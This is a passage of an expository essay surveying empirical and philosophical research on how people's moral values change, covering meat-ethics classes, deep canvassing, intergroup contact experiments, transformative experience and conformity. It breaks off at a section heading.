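If the argument worked by changing opinions, the students who most strongly agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical should have bought the least meat. They did tend to buy less, but the correlation between agreement and the share of later purchases containing meat was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. This may partly reflect poor measurement, since students with any later purchases made only about six on average, and so few purchases would hide much of any real connection. Some students may also have felt worse about eating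 meat without changing their opinion of farming.

The assistants who taught the classes on meat were all vegetarians, and some of them told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, which suggests that the assistant influenced students' views. The film may have influenced them too. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore repeated the study with mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film in only about half of the discussion groups. They compared dining-card records for 113 students who took the classes with records for 226 who did not.

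| What students received | Purchases containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, discussion and film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Essay and discussion | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| None of these | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The decline was four percentage points larger with the film, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few students. The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Afterwards, 51% of the students in the film groups agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56% in the other groups. So footage of suffering animals doesn't seem necessary, although it may help.

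Purchases also fell about as much under vegetarian assistants (from 30% to 23%) as under the others (from 28% to 23%), which is some evidence that students weren't simply copying their teachers. Opinions depended more on the teacher. Students condemned meat-eating more when their assistant had said they were vegetarian than when the assistant had said they weren't (d = 0.32). This isn't a clean comparison, because the assistants chose whether to mention their diet.

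The setting affected a third measure. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow, which looks more like conformity than persuasion by Rachels's essay.

Neither experiment had a group read a bad argument against eating meat, or a plain description of factory farms with no argument. If a bad argument had cut purchases just as much, it would be hard to say the students were responding to reasons. The essay on charity shows at least that a philosophical argument doesn't automatically persuade people. Students who read it were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had read about meat (d = −0.25).

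### How long people keep eating less meat

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors had hoped to follow their second group of students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the dining halls. The longest follow-up comes from a similar experiment with economics students, some of whom heard a 50-minute talk on meat, climate change and health. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) analyzed more than 100,000 meal choices in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*. Students who heard the talk reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years.

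That is impressive, but it fits poorly with the first year of data. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of meals with meat dropped from about 58% to 54% after the talk that year, then gradually returned to about where it had started. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same data, reports an effect that was strongest in the first semester and still significant over the full year. The comparison students bought more meat even before the talk (about 65% of their meals), so the estimated effect may depend on how an analysis handles that difference.

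The talk was also mostly about facts, so the students may have changed their orders without changing their values, as Joan did after the inspection report. Three years of changed meals are good evidence of a lasting change in behavior, but much weaker evidence of one in values.

Other studies show that people's stated intentions can be a very poor guide to what they do. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film in three randomized experiments. The film greatly increased people's intentions to eat less meat but had no detectable effect on what they ate. An AI system that chose a viewer's groceries based on what she said right after the film would probably buy less meat than she wanted to eat.

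*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports two small British experiments that recorded real meals. In Edinburgh, 16 of 22 people who had watched a video about farming and the environment used a café voucher on a meal without meat, compared with 5 of 17 who had watched one about renewable energy. In Cambridge, about 20% of the students who had watched a video on either the environment or the ethics of farming chose the plant-based option at a formal dinner, and nobody in the comparison group did, but neither video had a statistically significant effect on its own. These results support the claim that a presentation can change what people eat at their next meal. Each experiment recorded only one meal per person, so the results don't show whether the change lasts.

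### What does the work in deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long doorstep conversation in which the canvasser asks what a voter thinks, listens without judging and trades personal stories. A celebrated early study of conversations with gay canvassers turned out to be fraudulent after two graduate students, David Broockman and Josh Kalla, could not reproduce it, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. In their own experiment with 501 voters in South Florida, Broockman and Kalla (2016, *Durably reducing transphobia*) found that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

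A conversation like this contains facts, arguments, stories, sympathy and a friendly stranger, any of which might change a person's views. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) compared conversations with and without some of these elements. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters at home in Tennessee and California in the months before the 2018 midterm elections. Some voters had the full conversation about unauthorized immigrants, in which canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Others had a shorter version, which kept the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions but dropped the stories. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else, so that everyone in the comparison had opened their door to a canvasser.

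The full conversation moved voters toward more inclusive attitudes, and the effect was still there in a survey three to six months later (d = 0.08 on policy questions). The effect was small. It put about 53% of those voters above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. Voters strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies after the full conversation and 29% after the unrelated chat. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect.

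The arguments may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Averaged over the follow-up surveys, the full conversation moved policy views 0.09 more than the unrelated chat and 0.06 more than the arguments-only version, which leaves about 0.03 for the arguments. Voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about immigration, since it was all over the news at the time. The full conversation also lasted about 11 minutes and the arguments-only version about 5, so voters in the full conversation got more attention as well as the stories.

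*Listen for a change?*, a 2025 experiment, tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans on unauthorized immigration. Researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practiced careful, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and shifted views on policy, and the effect lasted five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive.

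In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) found across three field studies that asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own made no difference. Hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group was enough to reduce prejudice. Dave Fleischer, whose Leadership LAB practices the method, told The Assembly that voters remembered only that the canvassers were nice and what the voters themselves had said, but these studies suggest that neither changed their minds.

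The speaker's identity also seems to matter little. In the immigration experiment, canvassers who were not immigrants persuaded people nearly as well as those who were (d = 0.08 and 0.12). *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* pools eight experiments with 6,139 people and finds that sharing the speaker's age, gender or race did not meaningfully increase the effect.

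That leaves the story, and people disagree about whether a story is a reason. Hearing what happened to a family after a worksite raid can teach a voter something true about a policy's effects, and a reasonable person might well change her mind because of it. But Kalla and Broockman expected stories to work partly because listeners become absorbed in them, think less critically and argue back less. A story could work in both ways in the same conversation. An experiment could compare a story that bears on the policy with an equally moving one that doesn't, such as an immigrant's account of a long illness unrelated to immigration law. If both changed views on deportation by the same amount, voters would be responding to sympathy rather than to what the story shows about deportation.

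The effects last longer on some subjects than on others. In the immigration study, they lasted for months while President Trump was campaigning on the other side. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) tested canvassers' conversations with people about reducing the number held in jail and found an effect after one week. That effect held up less well after people heard an opposing message, and at six months. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary canvassing against campaign finance reform may have strengthened voters' support for the reform. Nearly all of this research measures survey answers, and no one checked how the Tennessee voters went on to treat immigrant neighbors.

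### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polling exposes people to much more argument. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, in which organizers survey a random sample of the public and then bring some of them together, usually for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts from opposing sides. The organizers then survey them again.

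In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care, and surveyed a comparison group that stayed home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. About a year later, the attendees still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote, whether they voted, and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, which is a change in behavior but isn't the same as a change in values.

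It is also hard to tell which part of such a weekend changes people's views. Participants get new facts, hear new arguments, meet people they would not otherwise meet and know that the organizers are watching, while a comparison group that stays at home gets none of this. Sending the briefing papers to a second group at home would show how much of the change comes from reading alone. Giving some discussion groups strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones would test more directly whether people respond to reasons, but organizers who promise balanced materials would have trouble agreeing to it.

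## What does experience change?

People at a deliberative poll spend a weekend meeting strangers as well as hearing arguments, and meeting the strangers may change them more than reading the briefing papers does. This is hard to test because people mostly choose whom they spend time with. If Christians with Muslim friends think better of Muslims, the friendships may have changed their views, or they may have made those friends because they already thought well of Muslims. A few researchers have avoided this problem by randomly assigning who has contact with the other group, usually by putting members of both groups on the same team.

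Most of them tested the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. He expected contact between groups to reduce prejudice if the two sides met as equals, cooperated toward a common goal and had the backing of the authorities.

### Teammates and strangers

When the Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, about 100,000 Iraqi Christians fled, and many believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, organized two-month soccer leagues for displaced amateur players. Mousa added three players to each Christian team, choosing at random whether they would be Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State.

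Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. The training figure is weaker evidence than the vote, because a mixed team that simply stayed together would count as a success, whereas nobody could vote for a teammate. Mousa points out that some mixed teams did more than stay together and recruited additional Muslims, but only 15% did so.

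Mousa found no detectable effect on behavior away from the field. Every player got an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a dinner with the Muslim players and their families. Men from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other men did. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but that belief need not lead someone to visit Mosul. Part of the pattern may arise because voting is free, while driving to Mosul takes money for fuel and some courage. With fewer than 500 players, the study could also have missed small effects.

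*Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth, 2021) studied much closer contact, in the Norwegian army. During eight weeks of boot camp, recruits train in squads of about six, share a room and may not leave the base. For the study, officers randomly assigned 781 men and 119 women to 153 squads, 57 of which included at least one woman.

| Men's view | All-male squads, end of boot camp | Difference in mixed squads | Difference six months later |
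|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams perform at least as well | 52% | +14 points | None detectable |
| Men and women should share housework equally | 66% | +8 points | Not asked |
| Does not wholly reject "I am feminine" as a self-description | 63% | +14 points | None detectable |

Men in the all-male squads also changed. They became 11 points less favorable to mixed teams during boot camp, so living with women mostly kept the other men's opinions where they had started. Over the next six months, when everyone had moved to new squads and saw less of their squadmates, support for mixed teams fell by about another 11 points among men from all-male squads, and men from mixed squads fell to the same level. Both groups seem to have adapted to the same surroundings. If each man had instead been returning to a settled disposition, opinion should have gone back to where it began. No way of assigning the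 rooms would have been neutral, because six men living together also influenced one another's opinions of women.

Only the housework question is plainly about right and wrong, and the army left it out of the later survey, so nobody knows whether that change lasted. About half the men had no usable answers by then, and Dahl and colleagues can't rule out a modest lasting effect on the other two questions. But the rest of their evidence also suggests little lasting effect. Men from mixed squads first took army jobs in which about 12% of soldiers were women, compared with 10% for other men, but after their service they were no more likely to study or work alongside women. Their views on whether women make good senior commanders never changed.

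### Allies and opponents

In both experiments, men from the two groups were on the same side. The economist Matt Lowe varied this in a cricket league in India, randomly assigning men to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and randomly choosing their opponents. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), he reports that men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. The effect extended to trading with and befriending other-caste men outside their team, but it was weaker there and limited to the village. Playing against other castes seemed to make relations worse, although the estimates are imprecise.

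A common goal therefore seems to help, but harmony may not be necessary. Paying Lowe's cricketers for individual performance, which made teammates compete, did not undo the benefits of playing together. Lowe also describes an experiment by Arkadev Ghosh in a West Bengal factory, where mixing Hindus and Muslims reduced output on tasks that required constant coordination. Those were the only tasks on which mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes to Muslims.

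### How large the effects usually are

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found only 27 experiments that measured outcomes a day or more after the contact. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to medium by convention. Lowe's more recent review covers 41 experiments with 39,623 participants and puts the average at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a yes-or-no answer from 50% to 54%. Lowe counted only outcomes that researchers had publicly named as their main ones beforehand, so they couldn't pick the most flattering result afterwards.

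Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 61 registered and unregistered experiments on face-to-face contact and found an average effect of 0.29. The average was 0.15 among registered experiments, and Clochard found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Lowe's figure is the better guide to what a new program would achieve, because registration leaves researchers less room to choose what to report. But it is an average, and Lowe expects about a quarter of future programs to make relations worse. In one experiment, Lebanese and Syrian teenagers who took a 12-week course together became less prejudiced, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. This may be because they had already had enough contact with each other during the course.

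Only a few of Lowe's experiments measured both feelings about the people met and feelings about their group as a whole. In those, the effects on feelings about the group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller. Clochard also found that effects on feelings about the group were somewhat weaker, but still positive. Clochard found no sign that effects fade over time, but suspects that researchers mostly follow up when the first results look good.

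All this makes it doubtful that contact usually changes values. A Christian who votes to give a Muslim player a prize but avoids Mosul may have believed all along that decent men deserve prizes, and learned only that this player is a decent man. Notes to the podcast episode *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describe a field experiment in India in which meeting many people from the other group corrected mistaken beliefs about it, while longer contact with one person built social and economic ties. Neither effect fully extended to the group as a whole.

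Warmer feelings between groups can also hurt the weaker side. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, which covers 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, found that members who had more contact with other groups saw slightly less injustice and gave slightly less support to policies that would repair it. The correlations were tiny (about −0.07), and contact may not have caused them. But someone who cares about equality could reasonably want to know about this risk before joining a program meant to make her friendlier.

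### Parenthood, migration and new jobs

Having a child or moving abroad changes far more of a person's life than eight weeks in a barracks, but researchers can't assign people to do either, so they have to separate change from selection. In an invented example, parents rate security at 5.0 on a seven-point scale and people without children rate it at 4.2. If the parents already averaged 4.8 before they had children, and the others haven't moved, selection accounts for 0.6 of the gap and change for only 0.2. Even this may understate the change, since a couple who have been planning a child for two years may have changed before the first survey.

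Selection certainly plays a part, because people's values influence which experiences they go on to have. *Implications of the Theory of Basic Human Values* cites American research in which men and women who preferred a career to a family married later, and people who were keen on children had more of them within marriage. In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Wehner and colleagues compared 248 first-time parents with 294 people who had partners but no children. Women without children cared more about achievement and variety than mothers did. But becoming a parent did little to change the average importance of any of the six kinds of goal studied, and each person's ranking of their goals stayed much the same.

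New mothers changed more in a Finnish study that followed couples from early pregnancy until three months after the birth. Mothers who had prized independence and excitement moved toward security and conformity, according to Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*. The two results are compatible because the Finnish study measured values and the other study measured life goals. Nearly anyone would also rate security highly three months after a birth, so a survey when the child starts school would be more informative.

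*Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) followed English police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited their new surroundings from early on, which suggests that they had chosen surroundings to match their values. Further change toward the new setting was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. The groups differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that bigger life changes alter values more. People's choice of surroundings and the change that follows can also reinforce each other. Smallenbroek and colleagues interpret the police data, collected before training and nine months after, as a sign that training strengthens values mainly in people who already hold them.

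These findings may help explain why adults' values look stable in short panels. Lersch notes that the panels that found little lasting change conflict with growing evidence that values change after major life transitions. Few people emigrate or have a first child in any four-year period, so even large changes among those who do would barely show in the results for the whole sample.

### Transformative experience

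Someone deciding whether to have a child might want to know how it will change her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't know the most important part of this in advance. Some experiences, such as tasting a durian for the first time, teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. Others change what she cares about most. Paul thinks having a child can do both.

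Paul directs this argument at the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person weights the score of each outcome by its probability, as Joan did with her lunches. When Joan was unsure how the farm treated its lambs, she knew how much she valued each kind of lunch and lacked only the probabilities. A person considering parenthood lacks the scores, because they depend partly on what being a parent is like, and she can't find that out beforehand. She also can't decide by predicting that she will be glad she had a child, because the experience may produce the preferences that make her glad. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

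Elizabeth Harman replied that other people's testimony can be enough to base the decision on. A woman can learn from parents who resemble her that she would probably find parenthood worthwhile, just as she can learn that a film is good without having seen it. Paul answers that a person who decides this way sets aside her own point of view in one of her most personal choices. That seems a real loss, but people accept it when they follow medical advice, and it doesn't make the choice irrational.

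Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposed treating one's own future ratings as uncertain. Suppose a woman thinks that if she became a mother, there is a 70% chance she would rate her life at 9 and a 30% chance she would rate it at 3. Parenthood is then worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2, compared with, say, 6 for life without children. This accounts for her uncertainty, but it uses only the ratings she would give as a mother. If she now rates a mother's life at 4 and would later rate it at 9, weighting the two ratings equally gives 6.5, so she should have the child, but giving her present rating three-quarters of the weight gives 5.25, so she shouldn't. Pettigrew's theory combines the ratings of earlier and later selves in this way, so someone has to choose the weights.

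Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. This reason suits someone curious about parenthood better than someone afraid of it.

The parents' goals hardly changed in Wehner and colleagues' study, which is some evidence against the claim that parenthood changes what people care about most. Paul could reply that six broad goals are a crude measure, and that a father who would now run into a burning house for his daughter has changed in a way that no question about achievement would detect. Still, the claim that people can't imagine parenthood beforehand has held up better than the claim that it remakes their values.

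### Aspiration

Paul describes a single decision that makes someone a different person. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people more often acquire values by working toward them for years. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. It bores her now, so she promises herself chocolate for staying awake. She can't yet say what is good about the music, because she is still hoping to learn to hear it.

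Callard says such a student acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. She already has some reason to listen, such as the chocolate or a picture of herself as a cultured person, but she regards it as a poor substitute for the reason she hopes to have later. If she only wanted a good grade, she could stop listening once she got it. Joan is an aspirant if she sees her weak concern for animals as a failure to appreciate something real, and visits an animal sanctuary to grasp it better.

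The student's trust in people who love music could give her an ordinary reason to attend concerts, the kind anyone has for following a recommendation. Callard argues that this explanation is not enough, because it doesn't explain why the student is dissatisfied with attending on trust. Her argument is persuasive about the student, but many people who take up running or religion may have only the ordinary kind of reason.

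It is harder to tell good aspiration from bad. A young man joining a cult may also work for months to see what his teachers assure him he will see, and he may be just as dissatisfied with his present understanding. His effort is no evidence that there is anything to see. Callard's account also doesn't fit every case that worries Paul. A woman can look after her nephews for years and learn a lot about children, but her own first child still arrives on a particular day, and she can't undo the decision if she has misjudged.

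### What a person can agree to beforehand

Contact researchers have sought different kinds of consent. Mousa told the players that the league aimed to build community and that their new teammates might not be Christian. The Norwegian recruits filled in surveys voluntarily, but nobody told them that the men who would live with women had been chosen at random. Neither study reports asking the men whether they wanted their views to change.

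If Paul is right, even a careful answer to that question would be limited. Someone can agree to an experience knowing how often it shifts people's views and by how much. Before joining a mixed soccer team, she may need to know little else, because the likely changes are small. With parenthood or emigration, she would be agreeing to a process whose result she can't yet evaluate. A refusal would be no better informed than a yes, so it would also be a mistake to treat every refusal as a considered judgment about the new life.

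Callard's account suggests that an AI system should ask people what they want more than once. Suppose Joan asks a system to help her care more about animals, and it books six visits to the sanctuary. After the second, she says she was bored. If the system followed her latest preference, it would cancel the rest, and if it followed her original request, it would keep sending her. The system would do better to ask whether she thinks the boredom shows that the sanctuary isn't worth visiting, or that she hasn't yet learned to pay attention there. She has a reason to go back if she thinks she still has to learn, but if she thinks the sanctuary isn't worth visiting, she has stopped aspiring and the system should cancel the remaining visits.

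Asking her repeatedly also lets her stop before she has changed much, unlike asking only once at the start. But each time she agrees again, the earlier visits have already influenced her, and the young man in the cult might also say yes at every stage.

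## When does social pressure change what people privately believe?

The young man in the cult might say yes each time because he has come to believe his teachers, or because they are watching and he is afraid to refuse. Anyone who heard only his answers couldn't tell which. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three ways other people influence what someone says and believes. In compliance, a person says what others want to hear, to win approval or avoid trouble, without believing it. In identification, she comes to believe something because people she wants to be close to believe it, and her belief depends on that relationship. In internalization, she holds the view because it fits her other values, and she would keep it even if the group disappeared.

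Suppose Joan joins a hiking club full of vegetarians and starts saying that eating meat is wrong. A researcher could ask her about meat in front of the other members, privately that evening, and again several months after she leaves the club.

| Process | In front of the club | In confidence that evening | Months after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Condemns meat | Doesn't condemn it | Doesn't condemn it |
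| Identification | Condemns meat | Condemns it | Probably doesn't condemn it |
| Internalization | Condemns meat | Condemns it | Condemns it |

The last column is the hardest to interpret, because Joan might change her mind for some other reason in the meantime. It is also the column experiments most often leave out.

### Moral judgments in front of a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites a recent replication with the same rate. Most who conformed told Asch either that they thought they must have misjudged the lines or that they hadn't wanted to stand out.

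In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024) asked 120 adults to judge eight moral dilemmas on video calls, either alone or after four actors had answered. Nobody who answered alone approved of a surgeon killing a healthy man for his organs, but 15% approved after all four actors had. When the actors objected to breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb, 62% of participants approved, compared with 78% of those who answered alone. The effect was statistically significant on four of the dilemmas and in the same direction on the other four.

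The effect looks larger in *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024). In this study, 103 Polish students judged at home whether people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. Two weeks later, each student judged the same people again in a room with three actors, who always contradicted the student's first answer. The students changed 43% of their judgments to match the actors. They changed a smaller share when the story was about someone causing harm (32%) than when it was about unfairness (52%).

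Students would probably have changed some of these answers without any pressure. The study counted every change as conformity and had no comparison group that answered twice without pressure. Bocian and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between moral judgments made roughly a week apart. If the correlation r were the same here, and the answers split evenly between good and bad, students would change (1 − r)/2 of their answers, or 15 to 20%, without group pressure. That leaves roughly 25 percentage points attributable to the actors. In a second study, the group were virtual-reality avatars and British students changed only 26 to 30% of their judgments, so the group's effect may have been closer to 10 points.

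Neither experiment collected private answers afterwards, but Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) did in *Opposing torture*. They recruited students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists, and told them they would discuss the subject with four others, who did not actually exist. Each student first saw the others' supposed opinions on a computer. Either all four supported torture, or three did and one slightly opposed it.

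On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the students' answers had averaged −2.28 beforehand. The answers they gave the group averaged −0.20. Minutes later, after they believed they had disconnected from the group, their answers averaged −0.23. The public and private averages were practically the same, although Capuano and Chekroun list this experiment as showing more conformity in public than in private.

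That looks like more than compliance, although the students still expected to meet the group face to face and may have wanted to stay consistent with the opinion they had just typed. Regression to the mean may also explain a little of the shift, because the analysis included only opponents of torture and had no comparison group. Its effect was probably small, because supporters were too rare among the students to study, so the opponents' average was unlikely to be far from the average for all the students. Asking the students again a week later, with no discussion to come, would have been a better test of what they believed.

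Students who saw torture as a question of right and wrong gave in less, even allowing for how certain they were and how much they cared about the issue. Skitka (2021) reviews research on such moral convictions and describes them as comparatively immune to peer influence. But the students' average moral conviction was 3.7 out of 5, and they still moved two points on average.

### How long conformity lasts

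Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, did measure opinions again later, though about faces instead of morals. Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed women on an eight-point scale. After each rating they saw the supposed average rating from 200 other students, which matched their own a quarter of the time and was otherwise one to three points higher or lower. The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings moved toward the group's, but the effect lasted no more than three days.

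Huang and colleagues concluded that the students' private views had changed temporarily, because mere public compliance would not have lasted for days. Regression to the mean can look like conformity in this kind of study, since a student who gave a face the top rating of 8 could never see a higher average. But regression would cause as much drift after three months as after three days, so it doesn't explain why the effect ended.

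Forgetting may explain why the students' judgments changed back. Few people could remember the group's ratings of 280 faces for a week, and students couldn't keep conforming to ratings they had forgotten. Joan, by contrast, would hear her hiking club's views on meat every weekend. Three days is therefore a poor guide to how long conformity on a moral question would last, although the study does show that a private judgment can change and then change back. The doorstep conversations about immigration, which gave voters a story to remember, still had an effect months later.

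### When only the perceived norm changes

A perceived norm, a person's idea of what other people do or approve of, can change while her own opinion stays the same. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times over five months around the June 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States. People's own opinions did not shift, but their estimates of other people's support jumped right after the ruling. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the jump was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. It appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

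The panel studies found that Americans had been changing their minds about gay rights for years, so the survey shows only that the ruling didn't noticeably speed this up. Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment in which they told participants that a favorable ruling was likely, and both personal attitudes and perceived norms became more supportive. But they measured attitudes right after participants read the prediction, so the change may fade as quickly as the change in ratings of faces did.

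Other evidence suggests that the law can change attitudes in either direction. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research by Eric Hehman and colleagues in which anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves. In the 15 states that had not, bias rose after the federal ruling, according to Inverse. These opposite changes could cancel out in a national survey. States may have passed these laws because local opinion was already changing, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the laws caused.

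*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) found a similar split between norms and beliefs in Rwanda, ten years after the genocide. For a year, 480 people in 12 communities gathered to listen to one of two radio soap operas. Half the communities, chosen at random, heard one about two villages in conflict, in which some characters befriend people from the other village and defy leaders who call for violence. The other half heard one about health.

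People who heard the story about the villages were no more likely to believe its messages, for example that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. For a listener who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, the program lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners also dissented more. When the researchers gave each community a stereo to share, someone usually proposed handing it to the local authority. Observers counted seven dissenting proposals across the six communities that had heard the story, compared with one across the other six.

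Paluck treats the questions about marriage and dissent as measures of norms. But the claim that people should speak up is a moral judgment, while several of the "beliefs" were about facts, such as whether traumatized people can recover. The listeners' moral views may therefore have changed more than Paluck's conclusion suggests. However, the question about bystanders was also a moral one, and the answers to it didn't change. Both groups also already agreed so strongly that intermarriage helps bring peace (about 3.6 out of 4) that agreement had little room to grow.

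### Opinions that people were already hiding

The Rwandan program also affected what people would admit in front of their neighbors. In private interviews, people who had heard the story about the villages and people who had heard the health program agreed equally that there was mistrust in their community. When researchers raised the subject in front of other residents, 39% of comments from the health program's listeners flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7% of comments from the story's listeners.

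Sometimes most of a population hides the same opinion. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same neighborhood, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. 87% said yes, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room had said so. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Men who support women working keep quiet because they think the others disapprove, and their silence helps convince the others that they disapprove too.

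The researchers told half the men, chosen at random, how many in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 points higher among the informed men. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men's wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives were working.

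In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% supported women working outside the home when asked directly. A method that let men report how many items on a list they supported, without revealing which, put support at 80%, so few can have been merely giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men in their experiment for their own opinions again after telling them how many other men supported women working, so they can't rule out that this information persuaded some opponents. Only 65 men in the experiment had been opposed, too few to settle the question.

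Agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work is also a weak form of support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that students underestimated others' support for women's work. But it found very different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

The Saudi men may have changed their minds years before the experiment, or may never have held the view their neighbors expected of them. In either case, learning what other people thought mostly freed them to act on an opinion they already had. In Rwanda and the United States, by contrast, perceived norms changed without a matching change in people's own stated beliefs.

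Joan could end up in the Saudi men's position if she gives up meat while her friends still eat it. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022), in *How do you know someone's vegan?*, invited 93 vegetarians and vegans in the Dutch city of Groningen to a group discussion, where they could sign a petition asking supermarkets to stock more food for people like them. When three actors declined to sign, the participants tended to decline too. When the experimenter had spoken up for meat-free food, participants signed even though the actors had declined. The actors' refusals probably hadn't weakened the participants' private commitment to avoiding meat.

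### When other people's views are evidence

A change of mind that comes from other people can be legitimate. Asch's participants who thought they had misjudged the lines were reasoning sensibly, since several people with normal eyesight rarely all make the same mistake. Psychologists call this informational conformity, as opposed to normative conformity, which comes from wanting to fit in. Capuano and Chekroun describe a mock-jury experiment with 241 students in which people who changed their votes had also partly changed their assessment of the evidence.

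Other people's agreement should count for more if they made up their minds separately. Suppose Joan is undecided about whether a way of keeping pigs is cruel, and thinks each of four friends has a 60% chance of judging such things correctly. If all four independently call it cruel, the odds that it is are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. If three are just repeating the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The actors in these experiments were reading from a script, so their agreement wasn't evidence, but the participants couldn't have known that.

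Some philosophers accept this reasoning about facts but not about morals, because they think a person ought to see for herself why something is wrong. Even on that view, Joan has a reason to think again when four friends disagree with her. If she then comes to agree with them for her own reasons, the change started with social pressure and ended as internalization.

### What a learner misses if it sees only public behavior

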